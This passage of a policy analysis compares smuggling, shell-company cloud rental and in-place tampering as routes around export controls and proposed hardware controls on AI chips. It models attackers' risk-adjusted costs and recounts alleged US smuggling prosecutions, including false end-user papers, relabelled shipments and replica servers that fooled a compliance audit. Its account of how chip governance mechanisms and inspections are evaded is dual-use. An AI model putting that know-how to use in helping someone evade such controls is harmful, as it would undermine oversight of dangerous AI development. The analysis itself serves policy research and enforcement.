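# Detection risk in comparing routes to ungoverned AI compute: smuggling, shell-company rental and chip tampering

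## Governed AI chips and three ways around the controls

AI accelerators are processors that specialise in the large, repetitive calculations behind modern AI models. The best known are data-centre graphics processors (GPUs) from the US company Nvidia, such as the H100. Building a leading model takes a great many of them. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) mentions clusters of more than 100,000 H100s. Chips are harder to copy than data or algorithms, and a handful of companies make nearly all the advanced ones, so governments worried about military or dangerous uses of AI have tried to control it through the hardware.

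A governed chip is an AI accelerator whose location, owner or use is limited by law, by a feature of the chip itself, or by both. Ungoverned compute is AI computing power used outside those limits.

### Limits in law and limits in the chip

Most limits in force today are legal. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department agency that runs export controls, restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022 and tightened the rules a year later. The restricted items fall under entries 3A090 and 4A090 of the US control list. These entries depend on performance thresholds, chiefly for total processing performance (TPP), a measure of a chip's computing power. A chip above the thresholds needs an export licence if it contains American components or if its maker used American tools or software, so the controls reach well beyond American exporters. BIS also publishes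 the Entity List of blacklisted organisations, which sellers check their buyers against.

These rules are much less effective after a chip is sold than at the moment of sale. *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain*, a December 2024 working paper from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, said that neither exporters nor Commerce officials had any reliable way to know who held a chip once it had left the country. In early 2026 the US had new licensing requirements for exports to China of the H200, a high-end Nvidia chip. *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026), from the Institute for Security and Technology, says those requirements are hard to audit or enforce once the chips are in China. Governed chips can therefore be lawfully located where US officials have little chance of inspecting them.

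Engineers and policy researchers have proposed to carry some of the limits into the hardware. The simplest proposal is a location check. A server at a known place sends the chip a challenge over the internet, the chip signs a reply with a private key that no other chip holds, and the server times the exchange. No signal outruns light, so the delay sets a ceiling on the distance:

distance ≤ (speed of light × round-trip time) / 2

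A reply after 10 milliseconds puts the chip within about 1,500 kilometres of the server, and combining the maximum distances from several servers narrows the area. A slow reply is weak evidence because a congested line can also delay the reply from a chip in a permitted location. O'Gara and colleagues suggest that a regulator who cannot rule out a forbidden location could assume the chip is there. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, a survey of twenty such mechanisms, cites an estimate that a software version with several dozen servers would cost under $1 million over several years. The check works only if the key stays secret, and *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) treats protecting the key as the main security problem.

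Attestation lets a chip prove cryptographically its identity and what software it is running. The H100 can already do this. The manufacturer fuses keys into the chip, the chip starts only with validly signed firmware, and a secure part of the server's main processor checks the resulting report. Nvidia designed this for cloud customers who share machines with strangers. Ansari, citing an analysis by the research organisation RAND, writes that it does not protect the GPU from physical attack.

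A usage licence, which is separate from a government's export licence, works like prepaid credit. The chip meters its own work, and when the credit runs out it slows down or stops until a regulator or manufacturer issues more. Intel already sells licences that unlock features of some of its processors. For AI chips, *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using A Minimal Firmware-Based Design* (2024) sketched a version that a firmware update could deliver. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) went further and proposed spreading thousands of small security blocks across the chip. Each block generates a random number, an authoriser signs it, and the block checks the signature and adds to its allowance. Each operation uses up some of the allowance, and at zero the block halts the ordinary circuitry it controls. The circuitry is off by default because nobody can reliably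 send a stop signal to a shielded chip in an unknown place. Petrie estimates that each block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would take up about 0.5% of an H100.

Few of these controls exist outside papers. Ansari rates export controls as deployable now, software location checks as near-term, and hardware off-switches as still needing research and development. Congress may speed up the location checks through the Chip Security Act, which would require companies to verify that AI chips stay in authorised places. The bill had not yet passed when Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* appeared in April 2026.

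### Smuggling, renting and tampering

Smuggling gives the attacker physical possession of the chip, so they can run it at any time and for any purpose, and no supplier can cut them off. The chip ends up in a country or with a user that the law forbids. Records usually list someone else as the owner because, according to CNAS, smuggling tends to begin with a legitimate shipment to an approved buyer, followed by a series of resales. In one reported case involving 2,400 AI chips, the smuggler set up a shell company in Malaysia, ordered from a reseller, and installed the chips in a local data centre to satisfy inspectors before sending them on to China.

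Someone who rents through a shell company uses the chips over a network and never touches the hardware. The chips stay in a data centre where they may lawfully be, and the cloud provider still owns them. A front company signs the contract, so the provider's records name the wrong customer. According to CNAS, setting up such a company online takes hours or days and costs a few thousand dollars, while investigators can need years to expose one. Cloud providers can ask who ultimately owns a customer, and a 2023 US executive order directed them to verify the identity of foreign customers, but a new administration revoked the order in January 2025. Ansari notes that a customer whom one provider turns away can also split the work among several others. However, a provider that becomes suspicious can suspend the account the same day, a risk that smugglers don't face.

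"Tampering in place" here means altering a chip at its declared location so that its governing feature no longer works. The attacker may be the lawful owner or someone with access to the owner's premises, and the records of where the chip is and who owns it stay accurate. The disabled feature might have limited how much the chip could compute, which other chips it could work with, or where it could run. A chip whose only limits are legal needs no tampering, and because most of these built-in features are still only proposed, much of the threat is hypothetical for now. The routes can also be combined, since a smuggler whose chips carry a usage licence must get past the licence as well.

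### How much protection is enough

The break cost is what an attacker spends per chip to defeat its governing feature. It has a one-off part, the research and equipment needed to find a working attack, and a part that recurs with every chip:

break cost per chip = (one-off cost / number of chips) + cost of altering each chip

An attack that costs $10 million to develop adds $10,000 per chip across 1,000 chips but only $100 per chip across 100,000. Whether tampering pays at scale therefore depends on the cost of modifying each chip. Petrie's scattered blocks are meant to raise that cost, since the attacker would have to disable most of them on every chip without damaging the surrounding circuits.

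How high should the break cost be? An obvious answer is "higher than the chip is worth to the attacker", and the older literature on smart cards runs along those lines: *The Role of Cost in the Integration of Security Features* (2021) observes that a hardware attack tends to be expensive and that its rewards may or may not justify the expense. That comparison leaves out the attacker's other options. Someone who can smuggle or rent will not pay more to tamper than the cheaper of those two would cost. In symbols, if B is the break cost, S the extra cost per chip of smuggling, and R the extra cost of renting the same computing power through a front, a purely cost-minded attacker picks the smallest of the three, and protection does its work once

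B ≥ min(S, R)

In an invented example, smuggling adds $20,000 to the cost of a chip, renting adds $12,000 and tampering adds B. If B is $3,000, the attacker tampers. If B is just over $12,000, the attacker rents. Raising B further to $60,000 doesn't change that choice or reduce the amount of ungoverned compute in use, so the chip designer has paid for $48,000 of protection that stops nobody. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) applies similar reasoning to gaming GPUs, which already give malicious actors small amounts of computing power. If the makers of powerful models guard them well, extra restrictions on new gaming GPUs would do little to hinder such actors. Ansari proposes a similar standard for commercial and non-state attackers, that circumvention should cost more than compliance. The two standards differ when the attacker cannot buy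 chips lawfully, because the cost of tampering can then be compared only with the cost of the other routes.

Designers have good reason to limit how much protection they add, because it also burdens honest users. According to O'Gara and colleagues, the main drawbacks are that a sealed enclosure has to shed the heat of a chip that draws hundreds of watts, that it keeps technicians from repairing faulty parts, and that even rare false alarms become a nuisance across thousands of chips.

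One weakness of the benchmark is that S and R rise with enforcement, so a successful campaign against smuggling and front companies can leave a chip underprotected even though the chip itself hasn't changed. Another is that B is hard to know in advance. Ansari doubts that Petrie's 40,000 transistors leave room for defences against side-channel attacks, which infer what a circuit is doing from signs such as its power use. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) predicts that on-chip mechanisms will have irreparable design flaws unless developers make a major effort, which could extend to replacing millions of insecure chips. If exploiting such a flaw required no physical work on each chip, the recurring part of the break cost could fall to almost nothing.

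### Attackers who fear punishment and attackers who fear exposure

Attackers differ in what they stand to lose. A firm fears sanction, meaning any penalty that follows once an authority has shown who was responsible. Its managers can go to prison, courts can fine it, and suppliers can stop selling to it. A state that evades the limits, directly or through a company it controls, has little to fear from a foreign court. It is harmed by exposure itself, which can lead to tighter controls, trade restrictions, or the collapse of an agreement that also restrained its rivals.

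O'Gara and colleagues classify situations by how much an attacker will spend and how much they care about being discovered, a scheme CNAS introduced in *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024). In minimally adversarial settings, attackers spend little and are very averse to discovery. In covertly adversarial settings, they will spend heavily but still want to avoid discovery. In openly adversarial settings, they spend very heavily and do not care who finds out. Petrie similarly separates covert from overt attackers. His main threat is a clandestine, non-state project with about $1 billion and real hardware expertise that wants to unlock chips covertly and in large numbers. His more ambitious threat is a state that does so overtly.

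Whether a real state would tamper so openly depends on what it has to lose. A state that receives no licensed chips and has signed no agreement can openly attack any chips it obtains, but one that buys under licence, or has accepted limits in exchange for a rival's, could lose its supply or the rival's limits if the tampering is discovered. These categories are assumptions about motive, and the studies don't include counts of how many attackers belong in each. Still, a firm with a lawful business to protect has good reason to hide its tampering, as does a state inside an agreement.

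### Resisting, showing and responding

Hardware designers have several ways to deal with an attacker who has the chip in hand, and they differ in how they affect the attacker's ability to keep tampering secret. O'Gara and colleagues define tamper-resistant hardware as hardware that some relevant attackers, but not all, cannot afford to alter. One example is Petrie's placement of security circuits right beside the circuits they control, where a careless edit ruins the chip. Tamper-evident hardware does not prevent an alteration but lets an inspector notice it quickly and cheaply, as with a mounting that shows whether someone has removed and reattached the parts. Tamper-responsive hardware disables itself. Some commercial security modules, for instance, delete the keys they need to operate when their sensors detect an intrusion.

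Tamper resistance raises the cost of breaking a chip's controls. Tamper evidence instead raises the chance that a break is discovered, and it works only if an inspector eventually comes. CNAS judged in 2024 that tamper evidence could provide enough security where occasional physical inspections are possible. Ansari reaches much the same view for states, on the model of the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors look for traces of cheating at nuclear sites. Neither measure helps much against an openly adversarial state that admits no inspectors.

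The benchmark B ≥ min(S, R) counts only money and leaves out the risk of detection. Suppose tampering and renting cost the same, but a bank or cloud provider may well notice a front company, while nobody opens a sealed server for years. An attacker who fears exposure will choose to tamper with the server, and may pay a good deal more to do so. A chip that looks well protected when only prices are compared could then be the weakest point in the controls. The reverse is possible if an altered chip retains evidence of tampering until the next inspection. How does including the risk of detection change the choice among smuggling, renting and tampering, and the protection a chip needs?

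## How the chance of discovery enters the cost of a route

Comparing routes that differ in risk as well as price takes a single figure for each route, covering both what the attacker spends and what they stand to lose. That figure is the risk-adjusted cost, R:

R = M + p(L + aS)

In the benchmark above, S and R stood for the extra costs of smuggling and renting. From here on, S is the sanction and R is the risk-adjusted cost. An attacker who takes risk into account picks the route with the smallest R, even if another route costs less money.

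M is the money cost per usable chip. If an attacker alters 100 chips and ruins 20, M is the total cost of all 100 divided by 80. For a rental, M is the price of as much computing power as one chip would supply. The probability p is the chance that an authority, chipmaker or inspector discovers the violation during the chip's useful life. L is what the attacker loses on discovery even if nobody learns who they are, such as chips that customs officers seize or unused computing time on an account that a cloud provider closes. The probability a is the chance that a discovered violation is traced to the attacker, and S is the resulting sanction, in money per chip.

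Suppose a route costs $20,000 per chip and carries a 30% chance of discovery. Discovery would cost the attacker $30,000 per chip, investigators would then have an even chance of identifying them, and the sanction would be worth $40,000 per chip:

R = 20,000 + 0.3 × (30,000 + 0.5 × 40,000) = $35,000

A second route that costs $30,000 and carries no risk is more expensive, but a risk-conscious attacker would prefer it. The formula describes the attacker's choice, so p and a are the attacker's own estimates. Secret inspections may find violations, but they don't deter attackers who haven't heard of them.

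### Punishment as a price

In *Crime and Punishment* (1968, reprinted in 1974), the economist Gary Becker treated lawbreaking as a choice like any other. On his account, people offend when they expect more utility from the offence than from spending the same time and resources on something else. He wrote the expected utility of an offence as

EU = pU(Y − f) + (1 − p)U(Y)

where Y is the gain, f the punishment in money, p the chance of detection and conviction, and U the value the offender puts on a given sum. For someone who values every dollar equally, this reduces to Y − pf, the gain minus the probability times the punishment. The risk-adjusted cost applies the same reasoning with two changes. It splits Becker's probability into discovery and attribution, and it adds L because an attacker can lose the chips without anyone convicting them.

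Becker also expressed the cost of a prison term in money, as the prisoner's discounted lost earnings plus the value they place on their lost freedom and consumption. The same term therefore costs a well-paid executive more than a courier. Other parts of S can shrink without any change in the law. For example, Grunewald and Aird (2023), in *AI chip smuggling into China*, expected the risk to a company's reputation to fall as smuggling became more common.

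A fixed penalty is smaller per chip when more chips are smuggled. A $10 million penalty is $100,000 per chip for someone who smuggled 100 chips and $1,000 per chip for someone who smuggled 10,000. In *The Optimum Enforcement of Laws*, Stigler (1974) observed that a thief who will lose his hand for taking five dollars may as well take $5,000. He concluded that penalties and the chance of detection should both rise with the size of the offence.

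### Why multiplying is only a first approximation

Stigler described expected punishment as probability times punishment only "as a first approximation". By that rule, a one-in-ten chance of a $1,000 fine counts as $100. The rule is exact only for people indifferent to risk. Becker showed that if the probability rises and the punishment falls by the same percentage, the expected loss stays the same but the effect on the offender can change. People who dislike risk respond more to the size of the punishment, and people who like risk respond more to its probability.

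The difference can be large when a loss threatens the whole firm. Consider a hypothetical firm worth $10 million whose owners find losing half their wealth equally painful whether they are rich or poor, an assumption economists call logarithmic utility. A 90% chance of losing $1 million and a 10% chance of losing $9 million have the same expected loss, $900,000. The firm would pay about $905,000 to avoid the likely small loss and about $2.06 million to avoid the unlikely large one. For an established chip distributor that could lose its suppliers and lawful customers together, p × S may therefore understate the deterrent considerably.

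For a shell company, the error is in the other direction, and the fine overstates S. A company that holds $50,000 cannot pay a $10 million fine, so S is at most $50,000 unless investigators reach the people behind it. Raising the fine has no effect on such an attacker, but raising a, the chance of attribution to the real owner, might.

Data on ordinary crime don't settle which correction matters more. Becker cited two studies of seven US felonies, including murder, burglary and car theft, which found that the chance of conviction usually affected the number of offences more than the severity of the punishment did. On his theory, this means that the offenders liked risk, at least over the range of punishments in the data. But they were individuals in the 1960s, and a trading company or a ministry may well not share their taste for risk.

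Offenders' attitude to risk affects how regulators should spend their money. If offenders were indifferent to risk, the cheapest policy in Becker's model would be to catch very few of them and punish those few very severely, since policing costs money and a larger fine costs almost nothing. That policy fails against an attacker who cannot pay, can hide behind someone else, or is beyond the reach of any court.

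### The cheat who fears being caught

The covertly adversarial attacker described earlier has a precise counterpart in cryptography, in the study of how parties who distrust each other can compute something together without revealing their private data. Companies might use such methods to compare figures without showing them to each other. Cryptographers used to design for two kinds of opponent. A "semi-honest" party follows the rules but tries to learn what it can from the messages it receives, while a "malicious" party may do anything. Protection against malicious parties was possible but usually too slow to use.

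*Security Against Covert Adversaries* (Aumann and Lindell, 2007) proposed an opponent between one that always follows the protocol and one that will cheat whatever the risk. This opponent is willing to cheat but wants to avoid the embarrassment and bad press of being caught. The paper's protocols guarantee that the honest parties will detect any attempt to cheat with at least a fixed probability, called the deterrence factor, ε. In the basic version, one party prepares two encrypted copies of the calculation, and the other opens one at random to check it, then uses the remaining copy. A cheat who corrupts one copy has an even chance of being caught, so ε is 1/2. With ten copies, nine of which are opened, ε is 9/10.

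Aumann and Lindell left the value of ε adjustable, because they expected a cheat to weigh the risk against the benefit. The simplest way to write that comparison is that cheating stops paying once

ε × penalty ≥ gain

If cheating would gain $100,000, the penalty must be at least $200,000 when ε is 1/2 and about $111,000 when ε is 9/10. The reasoning is the same as for Becker's offender, except that the protocol's designer fixes the chance of detection in advance. Nobody can do that for a chip in a distant data centre. Opening a random sample of sealed servers would come closest, although inspectors would arrive after the cheating had begun.

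Someone who cheats in only one run of a protocol in a hundred can be caught in at most one, however good the protocol is, so Aumann and Lindell tied their guarantee to attempts at cheating. In the same way, p is the share of all violations that are discovered. Regulators don't know the total number of violations, because it includes those nobody has found. Dividing the number of discovered violations by the number of chips exported instead gives a much smaller and largely meaningless figure.

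Detection alone may not be enough. In the original covert model, the honest party knows that the other side cheated but cannot prove it to a judge. According to *Public Verifiability in the Covert Model (Almost) for Free* (2015), this drawback keeps such protocols out of many practical settings. In *Calling Out Cheaters* (2012), Asharov and Orlandi had already proposed giving the honest party a certificate of the cheating that it can publish and that a malicious party cannot forge to frame somebody innocent. They believed that public humiliation and legal consequences would deter so strongly that even a small ε would suffice, but this was a conjecture about human behaviour that the cryptography does not prove. In the terms used here, the certificate raises a almost to 1, and a high a can make up for a low p when S is large.

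### How nuclear inspectors compare routes

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) was dealing with multiple routes to a forbidden end long before anyone governed AI chips. In the 1980s, its staff began to analyse how a state could divert nuclear material from an inspected facility. Its present method, acquisition path analysis, covers a state's whole nuclear programme. Analysts identify the technically plausible paths to weapons-usable material and break each one into steps (IAEA, 2014). On one path, a state takes uranium from a declared conversion plant, secretly makes it into targets, irradiates them in a declared research reactor and extracts the plutonium at a hidden site. The agency then aims to detect each step, without judging whether the state intends to take the path.

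The IAEA's older criteria for declared facilities set the probability of detection at 20%, 50% or 90% depending on the material, with higher values for material that a state could use directly in a weapon. *PATHFINDER* (Vincze, Mesojedec and colleagues, 2026) describes a software tool that the agency's staff were using in 2026. The tool attaches a performance target to each step and calculates the minimum frequency and thoroughness of inspection needed to meet it.

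A version that puts cost and detection on a single scale comes from researchers at the Jülich research centre in Germany. Listner, Canty and colleagues, in *Quantifying Detection Probabilities for Proliferation Activities in Undeclared Facilities*, draw the possible paths as a network in which each link is a process such as enrichment. Experts grade every link from 0 (very attractive) to 3 (very unattractive) for technical difficulty, time and cost. The average of the three grades is the length of the link, and the lengths add up along a path. The shortest path gets an attractiveness d of 1, and a path twice as long gets 0.5. The state's expected payoff from a path is then

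dβ − b(1 − β)

where β is the chance that inspectors miss every step and b is the penalty if they don't. Complying pays zero, leaving aside false alarms.

For example, if b is 1, a short path with d = 1 that inspectors watch closely (β = 0.3) has a payoff of 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4, which is worse than complying. A path twice as long that inspectors would probably miss (β = 0.9) has a payoff of 0.45 − 0.1 = 0.35. A state that compared only difficulty, time and cost would choose the short path, but one that also considered detection would choose the long one.

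The weak point is β, the chance of missing a violation. Listner and colleagues report good models of detection at declared facilities but none for hidden facilities or secret imports, which could be anywhere. Among other ways to fill the gap, they suggest assuming that a full set of measures works as well at hidden sites as at declared ones. This would put β at 10%, but they say nobody could really validate that figure. They also suggest counting past cases, but there are few. Jeong and Lee compare several such methods in *Comparative Analysis of Acquisition/Diversion Path Analysis Methodologies for Safeguards-by-Design Implementation* and likewise conclude that they depend on expert judgement and on the scenarios that analysts assume.

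Tampering with chips in place resembles diversion from a declared plant. Inspectors would know where to look, so they could in principle calculate their chances of finding an altered chip. A smuggled chip is more like a hidden facility, so any value of p for smuggling is an estimate with a wide margin of error.

### How risk builds up

A smuggler who moves thousands of chips will seldom move them all at once. If each shipment has a probability q of discovery and the shipments are independent, the chance of at least one discovery in n shipments is

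1 − (1 − q)^n

Stigler used this formula for repeated offences. If each shipment has a 5% chance of discovery, the chance that at least one of ten is discovered is 1 − 0.95^10, or about 40%. For twenty shipments it is about 64%. Similarly, a rented account or an altered server with a 10% risk of discovery each year has a 34% chance of being discovered within four years.

The probability to use in the risk-adjusted cost depends on how many chips the smuggler loses when a shipment is discovered. If the ten shipments are of equal size and officers seize only the one they find, the smuggler loses 5% of the chips on average, so p is 5% per chip. If the discovery also stops all later shipments but the earlier ones are already out of reach, the expected loss is about 24% of the planned chips. If it leads investigators to every chip in the scheme, including those already delivered, the expected loss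 is 40%. The expected loss therefore varies by a factor of eight even though the risk per shipment is the same in all three cases.

The cases with larger losses are more realistic for a scheme whose shipments share a broker, a front company or a set of invoices. One discovery gives investigators a name to search for, which makes the remaining shipments easier to find. Stigler similarly argued that an ordinary offender's chance of detection rises after each arrest because the police learn the offender's habits. He thought this gave criminals a strong incentive to make a few very large attempts, but added that larger crimes also attract more police effort.

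Shared paperwork can also make discoveries cluster from the start. In the extreme case, all ten shipments rely on one forged document. The chance of any discovery is then only 5%, but if officers recognise the document, the smuggler loses all ten shipments. The average loss is the same as with ten independent shipments, but a small chance of losing everything replaces frequent small losses, which matters to a smuggler who dislikes risk.

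In 2023, Grunewald and Aird estimated how smuggling into China might look in 2025 and compared a scattered scheme with a concentrated one. In the scattered scheme, many shell companies would place small orders with distributors, which would reduce the computing power bought per dollar by about 20%. In the concentrated scheme, a few working cloud companies would serve as fronts and buy in bulk, which would reduce it by about 3%, despite stricter vetting by the sellers. In terms of M, that is roughly 25% more per unit of computing power for the scattered scheme and 3% more for the concentrated one. The ranges around the estimated reductions were so wide (0.4% to 96% and 0.2% to 41%) that they support little more than the idea that scattering orders to avoid notice costs money.

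### Early and late discovery

L shrinks as a chip ages. Suppose a chip gives its illicit user $10,000 worth of computing in each of four years, and the risk of discovery is 10% a year. For simplicity, assume discovery happens only at the end of a year. Discovery after one year costs $30,000 in lost computing, discovery after three years costs $10,000, and discovery after four years costs nothing. Weighting each loss by its probability gives an expected loss of about $5,600 per chip. Multiplying the 34% chance of discovery over the four years by the full $40,000 would give about $13,800, more than twice as much. If newer chips make old ones less valuable over time, the early years account for more of the chip's value, and late discovery costs even less.

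*Recursive Inspection Games* (2014) builds this into a mathematical model of a contest between an inspector and a violator. It extends an older model in which the violator could cheat only once. In the new model, the violator collects a reward for each successful violation until the inspector catches one, which ends the game. The rewards can differ, and the largest may come when the violator has diverted enough nuclear material for a bomb. The inspector normally doesn't know whether a violation succeeded during a period without an inspection, but in the model's equilibrium the best inspection plan doesn't depend on knowing this.

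Training an AI model can have a similar threshold. Someone who wants chips for one large training run has most of what they wanted when the run ends, and seizing the chips a month later doesn't undo that. With this kind of problem in mind, the IAEA aims to detect an abrupt diversion within one month for fresh material that a state could use directly in a weapon, three months if that material has been in a reactor, and a year for material that needs more processing. A regulator taking the same approach to chips would base the interval between inspections on the length of a dangerous training run, not the life of the hardware.

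Prosecutors can charge a smuggler years after the chips have worn out, so late discovery reduces L far more than it reduces the sanctions term, S. Discovery late in a chip's life therefore matters little to an attacker who does not fear sanctions, but it still matters to a firm whose assets and managers are within a court's reach.

### Paying for the same risk twice

The risk-adjusted cost is easy to overstate when M is a black-market price, because a smuggling broker's price already includes compensation for the risk of prison and confiscation. Becker argued that in a competitive criminal market, the value of stolen goods roughly covers the thieves' time, their equipment and compensation for their risk. Stigler likewise expected net returns to level out across illegal trades after allowing for risk. Adding the broker's prison term through p × aS therefore counts it twice.

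Suppose a chip sells for $30,000 lawfully and $45,000 on the black market. The $15,000 difference covers the broker's transport, paperwork, profit and risk, so an analyst who starts from the black-market price adds only the risks that remain with the buyer. These might include losing a deposit if officers seize the shipment, or being placed on the Entity List if investigators trace the chips to the buyer's data centre. An analyst who starts instead from the cost of freight and a few shell companies, say $5,000 per chip, must add the broker's risk separately. Both methods are sound, but adding the broker's punishment to the black-market price counts the same risk twice.

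The word "usable" can lead to the same mistake. If one chip in twenty never arrives, a smuggler who buys chips at $30,000 each pays about $31,600 for each one that does. An analyst who counts the lost chips in M must leave them out of L, which then covers only further losses, such as the collapse of the remaining shipments.

Market prices also reflect scarcity, so the markup alone doesn't show a broker's chance of being caught. Grunewald and Aird assumed in their estimates that smugglers would charge only enough to break even, but noted in a footnote that high demand in China could let them charge far more. The buyer's M includes that profit whatever its cause. A state that runs its own smuggling network avoids paying the profit but carries the risk itself.

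## How chip smuggling is discovered

Although p is uncertain for smuggling, smugglers leave many records. The seller has a record of the order, a bank of the payment, a customs service of the declaration, and a freight company of the shipment and delivery. Most of these records look lawful on their own. In most of the schemes that US prosecutors have described, the servers went to countries such as Malaysia and Singapore. Exports to those countries needed no licence at the time, so the papers could be in order on departure. Smuggling tends to be discovered when somebody compares one record with another, or with the goods themselves.

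### Orders and payments

The seller sees an order first and can stop a smuggling scheme before any chips move. In October 2023, one of three people whom the Justice Department later charged ordered 750 servers, worth about $170 million, from a California hardware company. He claimed to be buying for a firm in Thailand, but prosecutors say the real destination was China. Of the servers, 600 contained chips that needed a licence for export there. By February 2024 the purchases seemed to have fallen through. The Daily Signal reported that, according to the criminal complaint, Nvidia and the server maker Supermicro had tipped off federal law enforcement.

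Other sellers filled orders that look implausible in hindsight. Hao Global, a company near Houston, Texas, was founded in 2014 but did nothing until it began buying Nvidia chips from a North Carolina supplier in October 2024. It operated from a vacant office suite with a fake address, according to Covering Katy News' *Fort Bend man pleads guilty to smuggling military grade AI chips*. Its owner, Alan Hao Hsu, had acknowledged in writing that the chips had to stay in the United States unless the government licensed their export. Signing such a statement adds no risk for a smuggler unless someone checks compliance. Hsu and others exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of H100 and H200 chips between October 2024 and May 2025, according to the Justice Department's *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network*. Hsu and the company pleaded guilty in October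 2025, and the court set his sentencing for 18 February 2026.

Janford Realtor, a property company in Tampa, Florida, had never taken part in a property deal. According to the Justice Department's *U.S. Citizens and Chinese Nationals Arrested for Exporting Artificial Intelligence Technology* (2025), four people used it as a front to send chips to China through Malaysia and Thailand between September 2023 and November 2025. Two exports allegedly delivered 400 A100s, the generation before the H100. Law enforcement stopped two more, one of ten supercomputers containing H100s and one of 50 H200s. The department did not say what first drew investigators to the company. According to FOX 13's *Two Tampa men indicted for fencing advanced computer parts to China*, one of the four had tried to rename it "Janford AI Solutions Realty" in May, perhaps because a property company's name did not fit its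 orders.

Officers arrested all four defendants in November 2025, and the charges remain allegations. Corvex had used one of them as a consultant and was about to employ him. The company told Fortune (2025) that it had no part in the activities described in the indictment and had withdrawn the job offer.

Banks see payments that the chip seller doesn't. Janford's operators allegedly received more than $3.89 million in wire transfers from China, and Hao Global and Hsu more than $50 million. A third company, Earthmade Computer, near Los Angeles, allegedly received over $176 million from two Malaysian shipping companies between January and October 2024 (Kovar, 2026, *Feds Arrest Solution Provider Owner In Alleged $300M GPU Server Smuggling Scheme*). Shipping companies are normally paid to carry other people's goods, so payments on that scale to a server seller look odd, but a bank would notice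 only if it knew what both businesses did.

In the most recent of the large American prosecutions, officers arrested Greg Lui, the owner of Earthmade, on 1 October 2026 on charges of conspiring to violate export controls, smuggling and conspiring to launder money. The Justice Department's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million* (2026) puts the value of the servers he allegedly bought and sent on to China during 2023 and 2024 at more than $300 million. He allegedly gave manufacturers false documents naming buyers in Malaysia and Singapore. When the Los Angeles Times published *California man's smuggling scheme sent $300 million in AI hardware to China* (2026), the court file listed no lawyer for him and the newspaper had been unable to reach him.

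In one transaction described in the indictment, a purchase order covered 27 servers with H100 chips for about $7.6 million, and a packing list showed them going from the Los Angeles area to Kuala Lumpur. Soon afterwards, one of Lui's alleged co-conspirators emailed a Malaysian government official to say that all 27 had gone to China. The purchase order and packing list agree, and only the email contradicts them. Malaysia had not imposed the American restriction, and it is unclear from the public accounts when American investigators obtained the email.

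### Customs papers and freight

Customs officers rely on what the exporter declares unless they open the box. According to KEDT, Hao Global's shipments went out under descriptions such as "adapter modules, adapter cards and computer servers". In a related case, workers at American warehouses allegedly replaced Nvidia's labels with those of "SANDKYAN", a company that doesn't exist.

Hsu sent his first chips to Singapore in November 2024, and they went on to Hong Kong. In February 2025, Commerce Department agents stopped a shipment of 32 chips in Atlanta. On 12 May an undercover agent watched workers relabelling chips at a warehouse in New Jersey, and the next day agents seized equipment worth more than $30 million. Prosecutors charged Fanyue Gong, who allegedly hired the workers, and Benlin Yuan, an executive at a Virginia subsidiary of a Chinese technology company. Both were in custody in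 December 2025 and are presumed innocent.

Seizing a shipment also alerts the smugglers. Yuan allegedly led discussions about what story his company could tell to get detained GPUs released. An investigator who stops one box early may intercept 32 chips but warn off the people smuggling several thousand. Waiting may let the investigator learn who ordered the chips, at the risk of losing them.

A licence requirement adds a record before the goods leave. According to EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China*, the Commerce Department announced in November 2026 that exports of advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil would need licences unless the buyer had its headquarters in the United States. Officials will be able to question a buyer in Kuala Lumpur before the sale. A front company can still lie on the application, but it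 has to lie to the agency that enforces the rules, and its story must match its bank records, premises and electricity supply.

Transit countries can also prosecute. On 24 August 2026, prosecutors in Keelung, a port city in Taiwan, indicted nine people over 130 servers containing Nvidia's B300 chips and alleged that 74 of them had entered China. If the other 56 never got there, the scheme lost 43% of its hardware, so L in the risk-adjusted cost was less than half the value of the chips, even though the discovery covered the whole scheme.

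### Resale and insiders

Anyone can see a listing for smuggled chips on sale in China. CNAS's *Preventing AI Chip Smuggling to China* (2023) cited reports of underground markets in Shenzhen and a video on Chinese social media in which someone showed off four H100s, apparently obtained illegally. A listing proves that chips got past export controls but seldom shows who got them through, and a large company buying thousands of chips doesn't need to buy through public listings. Public listings are therefore better evidence that smuggling happens than of how likely any one scheme is to be detected.

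Insiders know much more about smuggling but say less about it. The alleged Super Micro conspirators coordinated through encrypted messaging apps, which hide messages from outsiders but not from recipients. Fortune (2026) reported that, according to the indictment, an executive sent the Super Micro co-founder Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw a news article about chip smugglers and wrote that he was "very concerned"; Liaw tried to reassure him and kept asking about orders. In August 2025 a broker sent Liaw a Justice Department announcement of further arrests, and Liaw allegedly replied with a row of sobbing emojis and continued the scheme.

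If the messages are genuine, these men heard about other people's arrests. The news affected their mood, but it apparently did not raise their estimate of p enough to outweigh the profit.

### The servers that were counted

Liaw's case is also the best public evidence on how inspections fail. In March 2026 prosecutors charged Liaw; Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang, a general manager in the company's Taiwan office; and Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun, an outside broker. The Justice Department's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* describes a company in Southeast Asia that bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers at the defendants' direction in 2024 and 2025. The Southeast Asian company allegedly posed as the end user while a logistics firm repacked servers in unmarked boxes for China. Of the $2.5 billion in orders, prosecutors specifically say at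 least $510 million worth went to China, all between late April and mid-May 2025.

In August 2025, Super Micro's compliance team checked whether the servers were where the buyer claimed. The defendants had allegedly sent the real machines to China and filled the storage sites with thousands of non-working replicas. The team recorded 2,107 servers. According to EconoTimes' account of the indictment, one auditor was away, staying with a buyer in Southeast Asia.

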